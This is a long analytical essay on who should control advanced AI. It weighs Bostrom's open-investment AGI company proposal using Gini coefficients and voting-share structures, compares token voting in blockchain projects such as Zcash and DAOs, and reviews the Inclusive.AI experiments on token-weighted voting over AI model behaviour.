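The Gini coefficient is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the fraction of the total held by the poorest 10 per cent of people in the world, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. If *B* is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is *G* = 1 − 2*B*. With perfect equality, the curve is a straight diagonal, so *B* is one half and *G* is 0.

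Suppose that Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, own equal shares of a national AGI project and nobody else owns any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and *G* is 0.958, which rounds to Bostrom's 0.96. In general, if a fraction *p* of people share everything equally, *G* is 1 − *p*.

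For the investment model, Bostrom starts from a 2022 estimate that puts the Gini coefficient for global wealth at 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than wealth. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own about 35 per cent of all wealth but 54 per cent of publicly traded shares. Housing is the largest holding for many households, especially those with less than 5 million dollars, according to InvestmentNews' *Global wealth grew at fastest pace in eight years during 2025*. No standard database measures share ownership worldwide, so Bostrom guesses that its coefficient is between 0.90 and 0.92, which would make open investment a little more equal than the American project. He adds that governments would tax the profits and spend some of the money on people who own no shares.

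Newer wealth figures are consistent with the estimate but do not confirm it. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2 per cent. These two figures alone imply a coefficient of at least 0.76. The real one is higher, because wealth is also very unequal within each group. In 2024, the 1.6 per cent of adults with more than 1 million dollars held 48.1 per cent of wealth, according to UBS figures given in AdvisorAnalyst's *The Global Wealth Report 2025 by UBS*. Fortune (2026) reports that just over 41 per cent of adults now have less than 10,000 dollars, down from nearly 75 per cent in 2000. But in 2025 median wealth fell in most of the 56 markets covered by UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), even as total wealth grew by over 10 per cent.

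The bigger weakness is that Bostrom's calculation counts against a project for Americans only, but not against the coalition of democracies that Forethought prefers. Because *G* is 1 − *p*, a project shared equally by 10 per cent of the world's people would score 0.90, the same as the best case for open investment. The United States and the European Union together have a little under 10 per cent. Adding India would raise the share to more than a quarter and lower the score to about 0.73. Bostrom objects to coalitions on practical grounds, because they would need treaties and a lot of public money and would find it hard to keep secrets with staff from many countries. These are serious points about whether a coalition would work, but his own measure of fairness favours one.

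### A thousand votes a share

Bostrom applies the coefficient to "financial gains and influence" together. That is reasonable if every share carries one vote, but his example includes shares that carry 1,000 votes each.

A company could have 999 million shares with one vote each and 1 million shares with a thousand votes each. The thousand-vote shares would make up 0.1 per cent of the equity but carry 1,000 million of the 1,999 million votes, just over half. A founder holding thousand-vote shares needs just over 1/1,001 of the voting shares for a majority, compared with just over one-eleventh under the ten-to-one shares at Alphabet and Meta.

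If the one-vote shares were divided equally among everyone on Earth and one founder held all the thousand-vote shares, profits would be almost perfectly equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.001. The coefficient for votes would be about 0.5, because the founder would hold just over half of them and everyone else would share the rest equally.

| Who has the votes | Gini coefficient of votes | Can one person win every vote? |
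|---|---|---|
| Americans, equally | 0.96 | No |
| The world's shareholders, one vote a share | 0.90 to 0.92 (Bostrom's estimate) | No |
| Everyone on Earth has an equal part of half the votes, and one founder has slightly more than the other half | 0.50 | Yes |

By this measure, the company where one person decides everything is by far the most equal of the three. The coefficient works fairly well for money, because half the profits are worth about half as much as all of them. But half the votes plus one are worth as much as all of them, and if that majority always votes the same way, the remaining votes are worth nothing. A measure of control would have to account for how often a person's vote could change the result.

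The limit on each country's holding has the same problem. A government that bought 20 per cent of the imaginary company in one-vote shares would have 10 per cent of the votes. Citizens of another country could control the company while owning 0.1 per cent of the equity, far below the limit. A useful limit would have to apply to votes rather than shares.

These problems don't rule out the model, since AGI Corp could have a single class of share or sell its Class C shares widely. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, accepted the plan only if it heavily diluted or redistributed existing owners' holdings, to stop a few early investors from keeping the votes. But that would make the plan less practical, because Bostrom counts on the consent of the people who run these companies now.

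Even with one vote per share, fund managers would cast many small investors' votes. Bostrom compares the managers with elected politicians who act for many citizens, but the managers are less accountable. Savers who dislike how a manager votes can't vote the manager out, as citizens can with a politician. They can only move their money, usually to a manager that votes in much the same way.

### People who cannot afford a share

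Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence per head. If everyone put the same fraction of their wealth into AGI Corp, the poorest half of humanity would together have 2 per cent of the votes, while the richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, would have more than 6 per cent. Average wealth is about 6,500 euros in the poorest half and almost 1 billion euros in the richest group, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025), so on average each person in the richest group would have about 150,000 times as many votes as someone in the poorest half.

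Bostrom replies that the same people would probably have even less say under alternatives such as a secret American project or a privately held company. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers those arrangements, but it does not answer someone who wants a few important norms decided by one vote per person, whoever owns the company.

He also suggests that governments, sovereign wealth funds, religious organisations or charities could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and decide democratically how to vote. If AGI Corp were worth 1 trillion dollars, a tenth of it would cost a charity 100 billion dollars, or about 24 dollars for each person in the poorer half of the world. A group of governments or a few billionaires could afford that, but it would give the poorer half at most 12 per cent of the votes. The funds best placed to help belong mostly to countries with money to spare,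 such as Norway and the Gulf states. A gift of shares also need not include votes; the Class N shares that Anthropic is putting into its public-benefit fund ordinarily have none.

Poorer countries can influence AI companies without buying shares. Bostrom points out that any government can regulate AI products on its own territory and shut out a company that won't comply, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. This protects people who own no shares better than a small stake would. But a small country that blocks a leading model may lose more than the company does, and the block does not stop people elsewhere from using the model against that country's citizens.

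Another LessWrong commenter raised a more basic problem, which is that AGI might kill everyone, including people who never agreed to take the risk. Bostrom answered that AGI with the right goals could lengthen lives so much that people would live longer on average even if the chance of success were quite small. The commenter replied that they would refuse the gamble at odds of 99 to 1 in favour, and would not take it on behalf of others without asking them. Bostrom's sum bears on whether the risk is worth taking. It does not settle who may accept it for everyone, and people who own no shares have as much life to lose as people who own many. (Bostrom says that his paper does not address whether anyone should build AGI at all.)

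### Companies and political power

Forethought's main objection is that corporate governance is designed for running businesses and is untested as a way to control political power. At a private company that built AGI, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the AGI was powerful enough. Shareholders' rights depend on courts that can enforce them, and such a company might no longer have to obey a court.

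One historical test, the East India Company, supports Forethought's view. In the 1760s, its shareholders split their stock to win company elections. The company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and shareholders in London soon voted themselves higher dividends. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the company kept collecting taxes from people who had no vote in it. Parliament began to bring the company under control in 1773.

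Bostrom's paper predates Forethought's note but contains a partial answer to it. He doubts that a government project would be any more democratic. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of leaders in Congress knew about it, and Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it after President Roosevelt died. Under open investment, both the company and the host government would have to agree to a dangerous step, whereas in a government project only the government would. Bostrom also intends the model for the period before superintelligence, and hopes that people will find something better by then.

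Requiring two bodies to agree is an advantage, provided that both are independent and strong. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's government can watch it and take it over by force. Bostrom wants to make such a takeover as hard as possible. His proposal would leave the government its power to regulate but weaken the threat of seizure behind that power, and foreign-held keys to the data centres might also limit what the government could do in an emergency. The same promises weaken the safeguard that Justice Powell relied on in the Arizona case, a legislature that can change the rules at any time.

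Wide ownership could also weaken regulators. A LessWrong commenter argued that investing in an AI company is a moral hazard, because an investor who lobbies for rules that lower the company's value loses money. The comment was about AI safety advocates, but it applies more strongly to the officials and politicians Bostrom hopes to attract. A senator with $1 million in AGI Corp would lose $100,000 if a new safety law cut the company's value by a tenth. The investment gives the senator a reason to oppose confiscation, as Bostrom intends, and the same reason to oppose the safety law. Barring legislators and regulators from owning shares would help, but it would remove some of the political protection against confiscation.

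Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI improves very fast. In that case, he writes, much will depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions, and he suggests close contact between the company and a government task force. Even if people worldwide owned shares, most of the world would then be relying on a few executives and a few American officials.

The LessWrong discussion also raised the danger that insiders would quietly build an AI that favours them over other people, including other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials, university heads and charity executives abuse their positions too, and that critics need a reason to think companies are worse. One possible reason is that shareholders can use accounts and auditors to look for missing money, but have no comparable way to check whether a model slightly favours its makers when it gives advice.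 A government laboratory would have the same problem, however, so this is a stronger argument for outside inspection of models than for public ownership.

### Profits and behaviour norms

Open investment is much better at spreading profits than at spreading a say over AI's behaviour norms. If AGI makes the world enormously richer, a small holding could be enough for anyone. Bostrom imagines someone who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1 per cent of them, enough to give every person alive ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on this, since the wealth may never arrive and people often care about having more than others. Still, a small dividend is useful even if other people receive far more, whereas a small shareholder's votes carry little weight against much larger holdings.

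A LessWrong commenter who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the plan would legitimise a vast windfall for founders and early investors who, in the commenter's view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against taking money from people who followed the existing rules. Governments could still add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10 per cent on gains above 1 trillion dollars, as long as rates stayed well short of 100 per cent. Taxes can correct an unfair division of profits afterwards, but no similar remedy exists for a norm that owners have already built into a model that millions of people use.

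The same commenter recalled that Anthropic's offer would have put small investors' money into a separate entity whose manager held all the votes. Some such entities pass the votes on to their investors, but opening a company to investors does not guarantee them a say.

But suppose they do, and that everyone in the world owns AGI Corp in proportion to their wealth, with one vote per share. Suppose also that a norm brings in a profit but harms everyone by the same amount. Someone with *m* times the average wealth gets *m* times the average share of the profit, and so gains overall if *m* is greater than the total harm divided by the total profit.

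In the earlier example, the harm was ten times the profit, so only people with more than ten times the average wealth would gain. UBS's figures imply an average of very roughly 135,000 dollars per adult, which puts the threshold at about 1.35 million. People with over 1 million dollars held 48.1 per cent of wealth in 2024, so those who gain would have less than half of the votes and the norm would fail. Wide ownership therefore protects the public to some extent, since a company with 1,000 owners would have passed the norm.

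If the harm is only five times the profit, however, the line falls at about 675,000 dollars. People above it probably own more than half of the world's wealth, so the norm would probably pass. Shares are more concentrated than wealth, so real shareholders might pass worse norms than this. Bostrom expects shareholders in such a company to care about more than dividends, because its products could change their own lives. That would help with dangers that threaten everyone, such as a loss of control over AI, but less with a mistaken email to a small supplier or a norm whose costs fall mainly on people too poor to invest.

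The version with a single company would also remove the protection that competition now gives AI users. A user who disliked AGI Corp's norms might find no comparable model elsewhere, much like the farmer with only one bridge. With several companies, the user could switch, but Bostrom notes that if one refuses to sell a harmful product, another may sell it.

The latest version of the paper mentions the "golden share", which could separate investment in an AI company from control over its behaviour norms. A golden share gives its holder a veto, or the right to make one specified kind of decision. A company could sell its ordinary shares to the world and give a golden share over behaviour norms to a body that represents people equally, or to a group of governments. (Forethought's rival plan, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, gives governments a say through membership but leaves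 day-to-day decisions to the United States.) Investors would still choose managers and budgets, and would know before buying that their shares gave them no say over the norms. Bostrom regards a government-held golden share as a form of soft nationalisation, and therefore a step away from his model. Some investors would pay less for shares on those terms, and the discount would roughly indicate how much they had expected to earn from controlling the norms.

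## Token voting on blockchains

Nick Bostrom's AGI Corp is imaginary, but many blockchain projects already sell votes to anyone in the world who can pay. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so that no single company can alter it. Projects built on one can issue governance tokens, which let holders vote on the project's rules, usually with one vote per token. Holders mostly decide on fees, grants and software upgrades, and in some projects a program carries out the result automatically. People call an organisation that works this way a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

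Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which many DAOs run, and has argued against token voting for years. He accepts that these projects need some way to fund shared software and agree on changes to it, but he objects to deciding by token count alone.

### Buterin's argument

Buterin set out his case most fully in his August 2021 essay *Moving beyond coin voting governance*. He points out that token holders want the price to rise, while users may care more about low fees or private payments. Many users hold few tokens or none, so token voting favours a higher price, even if the project gets it by overcharging them. Large investors may also own tokens in other projects that deal with this one, and vote to help those projects.

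Small holders may together own enough tokens to outvote a fund, but each has little reason to study a technical proposal because a single small vote is unlikely to change the result. Many projects let holders delegate their votes to someone they trust. Buterin thinks delegation is worth trying, but the delegates still answer only to people with tokens.

His next point challenges the main argument for stake. A governance token combines a vote with a financial interest, and its designers expect that interest to discipline the vote, much as Easterbrook and Fischel expect of shares. But blockchain software makes the two easy to separate. Someone can put up other assets as security, borrow a million tokens, vote with them and return them. If the vote halves the token's price, the lender takes the loss despite not having voted. The borrower loses nothing, because the debt is a million tokens rather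 than a sum of dollars.

Exchanges can also vote with the tokens they hold for customers. In 2020, exchanges did this to support a takeover of Steem, a blockchain for social media, against the wishes of most of its community.

A token holder can also sell their vote. Suppose a bad decision would cost each of 1,000 participants an amount *D*, and a single vote has a probability *p* of changing the result. A voter who cares only about money will accept a bribe *B* if *B* > *Dp*. The expected cost of that vote to the whole group is 1,000*Dp*, so any bribe between *Dp* and 1,000*Dp* benefits the voter and harms the group.

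If *D* is 100 dollars and *p* is one in 10,000, the voter expects to lose one cent by taking the bribe, while the group expects to lose 10 dollars. An attacker offering five cents a vote could buy 501 votes for about 25 dollars and do 100,000 dollars of damage. Buterin argues that a bribe can be disguised from the many people who would refuse an open one out of loyalty, since a service that pays a little interest on deposited tokens can quietly auction off their votes.

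Buterin's prediction came true on EOS, a blockchain that launched in 2018. Its token holders elect the delegates who run the network, and the delegates are rewarded with newly issued tokens. In *Governance, Part 2* (2019), which first appeared in 2018, Buterin estimated these rewards at about 400 million dollars a year and expected voters to choose whichever delegates bribed them best. The first EOS constitution banned vote-buying, but accusations began within months. In 2019 a user agreement that did not mention vote-buying replaced the constitution, and payments to voters soon became normal.

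Outright attacks have still been rarer than one would expect from the arithmetic. Buterin attributed this in 2021 to many holders' loyalty to their projects, the small markets for borrowing tokens, and the difficulty of bribing a few wealthy holders who knew one another. The last reason is a problem for proposals to fix token voting by spreading tokens more widely, because small holders are cheaper to bribe.

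One vote per person might not solve this either. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that vote-buying threatens any blockchain vote in which people create their own digital keys, even with identity checks, and that it is unclear whether such votes can achieve anything better than plutocracy. Buterin is more hopeful. He wants to combine checks that each account belongs to a different person with ballots designed to prevent vote-selling.

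### The dispute over Zcash

Zcash is a digital currency that lets people hide who is paying whom, and how much. The network can check that a payment is valid without access to these details. This privacy resembles a behaviour norm in that the same rules protect every user, including someone with five dollars' worth of the currency. It is also a shared good, because a hidden payment is harder to trace when many other people hide theirs.

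In late 2025, people involved in Zcash argued over who should control its grants. A community panel, in which each member had one vote, elected the five-member committee that awarded many of the grants. Some people wanted holders of the currency, ZEC, to have more of the power. Analytics Insight's *Vitalik Buterin Warns Token Voting Could Weaken Zcash Privacy and Long-Term Governance* reports that on 30 November Buterin urged the project to resist "the dark hand of token voting". He thought token voting was worse than the existing arrangement, and warned that privacy might erode if decisions followed the wishes of the "median token holder".

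In a token vote, the holder of the median coin can be quite unlike the typical holder. Suppose five investors own 12 coins each, 40 ordinary users own one each, and the investors all care less about privacy than the users do. If we rank the 100 coins by how much their owners care about privacy, the middle coins belong to an investor. The ordinary users lose the vote even though they make up eight in nine holders.

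An exchange might then offer to list ZEC if its developers made payments easier to trace. An investor who never makes private payments would gain if the listing raised the price. Easier tracing could endanger someone hiding their savings from a violent former partner, and that person might own very few coins.

Investors do have a reason to protect privacy, because it is Zcash's main selling point. According to Fortune (2026), ZEC rose from about 50 dollars in mid-September 2025 to more than 700 in mid-November, as well-known figures in the industry promoted it as a private supplement to Bitcoin. Investors who bought it for its privacy would be foolish to vote that away, but those who bought because the price was rising, and planned to sell within a month, might not mind.

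One of the promoters, Naval Ravikant, an early investor in the entity behind Zcash, objected to relying on trusted committees. His worry is reasonable because people can lobby, sue or threaten five committee members much more easily than thousands of anonymous holders, and it matters more for a currency meant to spare people from trusting a bank. Zcash's history gives it some support. Shielded Labs' *Thoughts on Polling & Governance* describes an earlier system in which two organisations, the Electric Coin Company and the Zcash Foundation, both had to agree to any change. That arrangement ended when the company withdrew. In January 2026 the company's entire staff resigned in a dispute with the board of its non-profit parent.

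A month later, polls on the next upgrade gave Buterin's warning a first test. The Zcash Foundation's *NU7 Polling Results* compares the community panel, which votes by head, with coinholders, who vote by coin:

| Proposal | Panel | Coinholders |
|---|---|---|
| Make private funds recoverable if quantum computers break the present cryptography | 90.5% for | 94.6% for |
| Destroy part of the transaction fees, which makes coins scarcer | 78% for | 80.1% for |
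| Change the schedule for issuing new coins | 84% for | 83.5% against |
| Let people issue other private tokens on Zcash | 70.4% for | 98.6% against |

Both groups also strongly supported a project to speed up private payments. So coinholders did not vote to weaken the privacy that users already had, but they overwhelmingly refused to extend it to other tokens. Nobody is sure why. *ZEC Holders Vote Against Privacy Token Standard* (Capozzalo and Omelchenko, 2026) mentions a 2024 legal paper, which warned that issuers of such tokens might run into American rules on sanctions, securities and money transfers. Holders may also have thought the feature too complicated. Almost everything they supported would plausibly raise the coin's price, so the poll doesn't show whether they value privacy for its own sake.

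Turnout was also low, at 7.25 per cent of the coins in circulation, and each question drew between 55 and 210 ballots. A forum user pointed out that the opponents of private tokens therefore held less than 7.5 per cent of all coins. Another complained that, because the ballots were secret, nobody could tell how many coins the supporters of any argument held.

Zcash has since given coinholders a larger role, but not full control. According to Shielded Labs' *NU7.1 poll*, their votes on the software are advisory, and a change takes effect only when the people who run the network adopt it. Buterin's 2021 essay lists advisory votes among the better options, because people can ignore the result if they find that someone bought it. Coinholders do decide some spending. Zcash sets aside 20 per cent of the rewards for each new block of transactions to pay for development. Coinholders choose the grants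 for 12 percentage points of this, and the committee gets the other 8.

The committee's future was put to a vote again in polls that closed on 1 December 2026. *NU7.1 Polling Results* (2026) lists seven groups to consult, including coinholders, the panel, engineers and the mining pools that process transactions. The organisers say they will look for broad support across these groups. This is a looser version of the two counts at Tulare, with no rule for resolving disagreements between the groups. It gives users without much ZEC a better chance of influencing the outcome than a pure token vote would, as long as the organisers choose the groups fairly.

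### When large holders turn on users

In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, Han, Lee and Li (2026) work out when a large token holder, or "whale", will vote for something that harms everyone else. Their model has one whale and many small users, who all need tokens to use a service. A proposal would make the service worse but give the whale a private benefit, such as a payment from the project's funds. The users all vote against it, so under majority rule the whale needs half the tokens. Buying them pushes up the price, and selling them later pushes it down.

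The whale goes ahead if

*B* > *θPy* + *C*,

where *B* is the private benefit, *P* the value of all the tokens, *θ* the fraction of that value the proposal destroys, *y* the fraction of tokens the whale already owns, and *C* the extra cost of trading. A bigger initial holding means a bigger loss on the whale's own tokens, but fewer tokens left to buy.

The table uses invented numbers and leaves out the cost of selling. The tokens are worth 100 million dollars, the proposal destroys a fifth of that value, and buying a further fraction *d* of the tokens costs an extra 100*d*² million dollars.

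| Tokens the whale already owns | Loss on those tokens | Extra cost of buying up to half | Private benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 million | 16 million | 18 million |
| 40% | 8 million | 1 million | 9 million |
| 60% | 12 million | 0 | 12 million |
| 80% | 16 million | 0 | 16 million |

The whale with 40 per cent is the most dangerous, because it can win the vote cheaply and would bear less than half of the damage. This partly supports the case for stake, since an owner with 80 per cent needs a much larger bribe to wreck the project. But even that owner will destroy 20 million dollars of value for a private benefit of 17 million.

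The model includes only token holders, so its formula omits harm to outsiders unless that harm lowers the token's price, however large the whale's stake is.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* uses votes from 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. On average, the three largest voters cast about two-thirds of the votes, and in a typical week with a vote only 28 people took part. Han and colleagues measure concentration by squaring each voter's share of the votes and adding up the results, so that 1 means a single voter cast them all. They report that a rise in concentration of one standard deviation, or 0.27, is associated with 3.9 percentage points lower weekly growth in the money people deposit.

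That figure leaves out part of their equation, in which the effect weakens as concentration rises. With that part included, the same rise from an average starting point is associated with growth about 1.2 points lower. Slower growth is also only indirect evidence that whales are doing harm, since a dull project may keep a few large holders and lose everyone else. Han and colleagues try to address this by studying projects that gave tokens away, which spread out the votes, and they get similar results. But free tokens may attract users for reasons unrelated to how votes are distributed.

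In the model, several things restrain a whale. A more valuable service gives it more to lose, and tokens that are hard to trade make a majority expensive to buy. But such tokens are also inconvenient for ordinary users, so Han and colleagues prefer to lock up the tokens of people who vote. At Curve, an exchange for digital currencies, holders get more votes if they lock their tokens for longer, up to four years. A whale that passes a harmful proposal then has to keep its tokens and bear the consequences.

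In projects with rules of this kind, weekly growth was 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points higher for users and, in the full sample, 5.6 to 7.2 points higher for deposits. A voting rule alone is unlikely to have effects this large. An extra 5.6 points every week would give a project about 17 times the deposits of a similar project after a year.

Buterin doubts that locks work and compares them to a newspaper's paywall, because someone can lock tokens on other people's behalf and issue a substitute that trades freely. At Curve, for example, a project called Convex locked its depositors' tokens, gave them a substitute they could sell, and came to control about half of the votes. I think Buterin is right about sophisticated holders, but a lock that takes some effort to get around may still deter a careless or hurried attack.

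### Public rules and the freedom to leave

The best defence of token voting is that it happens in the open. A former head of growth at the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports a network built on Ethereum, has compared Arbitrum's rule changes with those of AI companies. Changing Arbitrum's constitution required 4.5 per cent of the voting tokens to take part, a majority of those to vote in favour, and at least 37 days to pass. A public blockchain recorded every change. An AI company can rewrite its model specification overnight, and outsiders can do little except complain.

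This openness let people notice in 2023 that the Arbitrum Foundation had begun moving tokens before holders had approved its budget. Holders rejected the package that included the budget, and the foundation split it into smaller proposals. But if only 4.5 per cent of the tokens were voted, a small group with less than 2.3 per cent could amend the constitution. Public votes are also easier to buy, because the buyer can check how the seller voted.

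The notice period and the public record don't depend on weighting votes by tokens. OpenAI or Anthropic could promise 37 days' notice of any change to its norms, whoever had the final say. The former Arbitrum executive does not propose that token holders choose an AI's values, and points to Ireland's citizens' assembly, where 99 randomly chosen people discussed abortion.

Openness would also achieve less for AI than it does for blockchains. On a blockchain, the rule people vote on can be the program itself, and anyone can check that it is running. A vote to change a model specification has no effect until a company trains the model differently, and outsiders cannot read a trained model to see whether it follows the new wording.

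Defenders of token voting also say that people who lose a vote can leave by selling their tokens. Selling protects their money if they act before the price falls, but it also transfers their votes to people who mind the decision less. If Zcash's most privacy-minded holders sold their tokens after losing a vote, supporters of privacy would be more likely to lose the next vote on it.

They can also "fork" the project, copying its code and records and continuing under different rules. Much of Steem's community did this in 2020 and moved to a new blockchain called Hive. Buterin would like forks to punish people as well, by destroying the new chain's copies of any tokens used to vote for an attack, even if their owners had lent them out. That would make holders more careful about how they vote and whom they lend to. He also suggests delaying decisions by about 90 days to give people time to leave.

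Forking works less well when a project holds things that a fork can't copy. Buterin contrasts Tezos, a blockchain whose users could copy everything with only the effort of coordinating, with MakerDAO, a lending project, where the assets that people had deposited would stay behind. AI models also differ in whether users can copy them. If a model's makers have published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with enough computing power can copy and retrain it, whereas users of Claude or GPT can only cancel their accounts.

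Leaving does very little for people who never used the system. Suppose a landlord uses an AI model to screen tenants, and its owners vote for a norm that makes it more suspicious of people who have moved often. A rejected applicant has no tokens to sell or account to close. The applicant could in theory copy the model and correct the norm, but the landlord would keep using the original. Users could help if enough of them left in protest to reduce the owners' income, but they would have to care about the applicant, much as Hart and Zingales rely on shareholders being decent.

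Forking an AI model can make outsiders worse off. When people fork a blockchain, the new rules mainly affect those who choose to join the new chain. But if most token holders voted to stop an image model from undressing people in photographs, the losing side could copy the model and remove the rule, and the people in the photographs could not opt out.

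## Two experiments that gave some voters more tokens

Token holders vote on fees, grants and software, but hardly ever on how an AI model should behave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that people have explored community governance of AI alignment but have not put it into practice. Bittensor, a network of computers that train AI models together, does use token voting, but to run parts of the network and divide up the rewards. The closest thing to a test is a pair of experiments on Inclusive.AI, a website where people voted on what an AI model should do.

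The website randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, one for each combination of two ways of dividing the tokens and two ways of counting them. Either everyone got the same number of tokens, or a fifth of the voters got four-fifths of them. Under weighted voting, each token a person puts on an option counts as one vote. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens the person puts on that option, so four tokens count as two votes and 16 count as four.

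Suppose 30 people share 3,000 tokens. Six hold 400 each and the other 24 hold 25 each. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, the six large holders cast 2,400 of the 3,000 votes under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting they have 20 votes each and the others have five, so the six cast 120 votes in total and so do the 24. Quadratic voting cuts the large holders' share of the vote from 80 per cent to half, which is still two and a half times their share of the group.

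*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) calls the version that applies to token holdings "square-root voting". It works only if each person has one account. Someone who split 400 tokens evenly across 16 accounts would have 80 votes instead of 20.

### A nurse and a chief executive

The earlier experiment dates from about 2023. For *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people who had a visual impairment or came from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. They chose these groups because AI companies' design decisions often harm them more than other people. One of their examples is Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people find out what is in front of them. Its new AI service would not describe people in photographs, and blind users protested that nobody had asked them.

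Sharma and colleagues suggest giving an underserved group extra votes when a proposal especially concerns it. This would apply the proportionality principle by allocating tokens according to need rather than wealth. A blind person has far more at risk in a rule about describing people in photographs than a sighted investor does. A stranger in a photograph who doesn't want an app to describe them may also have far more at risk, so somebody would have to decide whose need counts.

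Participants looked at a picture that the image model DALL·E had generated from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". They discussed stereotypes with a chatbot and then with one another. Finally, they divided their tokens among four options: leave the model unchanged, let it use more information about the user, have it track and apply the user's preferences, or add tags to the request.

In the first round, with 102 people, the distribution of tokens had no significant effect on how people divided theirs (p = 0.63). If the distribution made no difference, gaps at least this large would still turn up 63 per cent of the time. Tracking preferences received the most tokens on average in all four groups, at 30 to 34 per cent. The method of counting mattered more (p = 0.02). People put about 15 per cent of their tokens on "additional user information" under quadratic voting and more than 25 per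 cent under weighted voting.

The groups had only 24 to 27 people each, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points. Among blind participants, the distribution of tokens seemed to matter more, mainly under weighted voting. Sharma and colleagues call that result significant, but its p-value of 0.08 misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence is weak.

In the discussions, some people from the Global South thought the nurse and the chief executive were standing improperly close together, a concern the Americans did not raise. They were also more willing to accept a picture that was only roughly right. If tokens had been allocated by wealth, the Americans would probably have held most of them, and the complaint about the nurse would have counted for very little.

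### A presidential debate

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Sharma, Potter and colleagues repeated the design with a political subject. An OpenAI grant supported the research. The 114 participants were Americans who already used generative AI. They saw GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it, and had 48 hours to vote on how the model should describe such videos. The table gives the average percentage of their tokens that people put on each option.

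| Group | People | Keep the current model | Give more specific facts | Add a user feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, equal tokens | 29 | 8 | 43 | 15 | 26 |
| Quadratic voting, unequal tokens | 30 | 12 | 33 | 22 | 31 |
| Weighted voting, equal tokens | 27 | 12 | 39 | 19 | 29 |
| Weighted voting, unequal tokens | 28 | 14 | 40 | 19 | 24 |

The rows add up to less than 100, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent. "More specific facts" came first in every group. Under quadratic voting, it scored ten points lower with unequal tokens than with equal ones, but individuals varied so widely that a difference this large between two groups of about 30 would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

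Participants then rated the process on five-point scales. Equal tokens raised perceived political equality by 0.81 points, a large effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But participants were most satisfied, with an average of 4.17, under quadratic voting with unequal tokens. The other three groups averaged between 3.89 and 3.96, and the lowest was the group that used quadratic voting with equal tokens, the combination Sharma and colleagues favour.

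People may notice inequality in a vote without minding it much, but the averages are weak evidence of this because they combine people who had many tokens with people who had few. If the six large holders in the most satisfied group had all given the top score, the other 24 would have averaged 3.96, the same as the next most satisfied group. The difference between 4.17 and 3.89 is also small enough to be due to chance.

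The political-equality coefficient has the right sign. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) include the survey questions in a longer version of the paper. People rated how much they agreed that the wealthy have no more political influence than ordinary citizens, and that all ethnic and religious groups have equal rights and influence. Agreement means more equality, so a positive coefficient for equal tokens matches the text. The abstract attributes this effect to quadratic voting, but the coefficient is for the equal distribution of tokens.

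The signs of some other coefficients are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting and equal tokens made people less worried about unexpected outcomes, with coefficients of 0.48 and 0.40. But the survey asked whether the distribution of tokens "can result in unexpected outcomes", so positive numbers should mean more worry. They may have reversed the scores first. A figure caption in the conference paper gives the statement with the opposite wording, and in the image experiment, equal tokens had a coefficient of −0.97 on the original wording, which does mean less worry.

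The image experiment has a mismatch that is harder to explain. The text says that equal tokens made the process seem better at maintaining order, but the coefficient is −0.31. The coefficient for decisiveness is −0.43, which would make sense if people had rated how "indecisive" the process was, as they did in the debate experiment. But no version of the statement about order is reversed in this way. These two results are best left out of any argument about equal tokens.

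### Large holders by lottery

Neither experiment tests the worry behind the plutocracy objection, that people with a large stake want different norms from everyone else. A random draw decided who got most of the tokens. The tokens were worth no money, and some participants doubted that developers would act on the result. Participants with many tokens therefore had no more reason than anyone else to prefer facts to emotions.

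Suppose large holders are a fraction *q* of the voters and cast a fraction *w* of the votes. A fraction *h* of them support a proposal, compared with a fraction *s* of everyone else. Counting by head gives *qh* + (1 − *q*)*s* in favour, and counting by stake gives *wh* + (1 − *w*)*s*. The difference between the two counts is

(*w* − *q*)(*h* − *s*).

When a fifth of the voters cast four-fifths of the votes, their share of the votes minus their share of the voters (*w* − *q*) is 0.6, so weighting moves the result by six-tenths of the gap in opinion between them and the other voters. Under quadratic voting, the large holders cast half the votes, and the shift is three-tenths of the gap. If a random draw decides who gets more tokens, the gap is zero on average, so weighting has no effect on average, however unequal the tokens are.

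Weighted voting makes any single result more erratic. In the example with 30 people, six cast most of the votes, and the result varies about as much as it would in a group of nine people with equal tokens.

The debate experiment's table is also limited because it averages how individuals divided their tokens, counting each person equally whether they held 400 tokens or 25. Counting every token equally instead could produce a different winner, most easily in the group where facts led emotions by two points. Sharma and colleagues note that the gap between the emotions and feedback options was narrower with unequal tokens, and attribute this to the influence of the large holders. But large holders make up only about a fifth of each average, so the table cannot show that influence.

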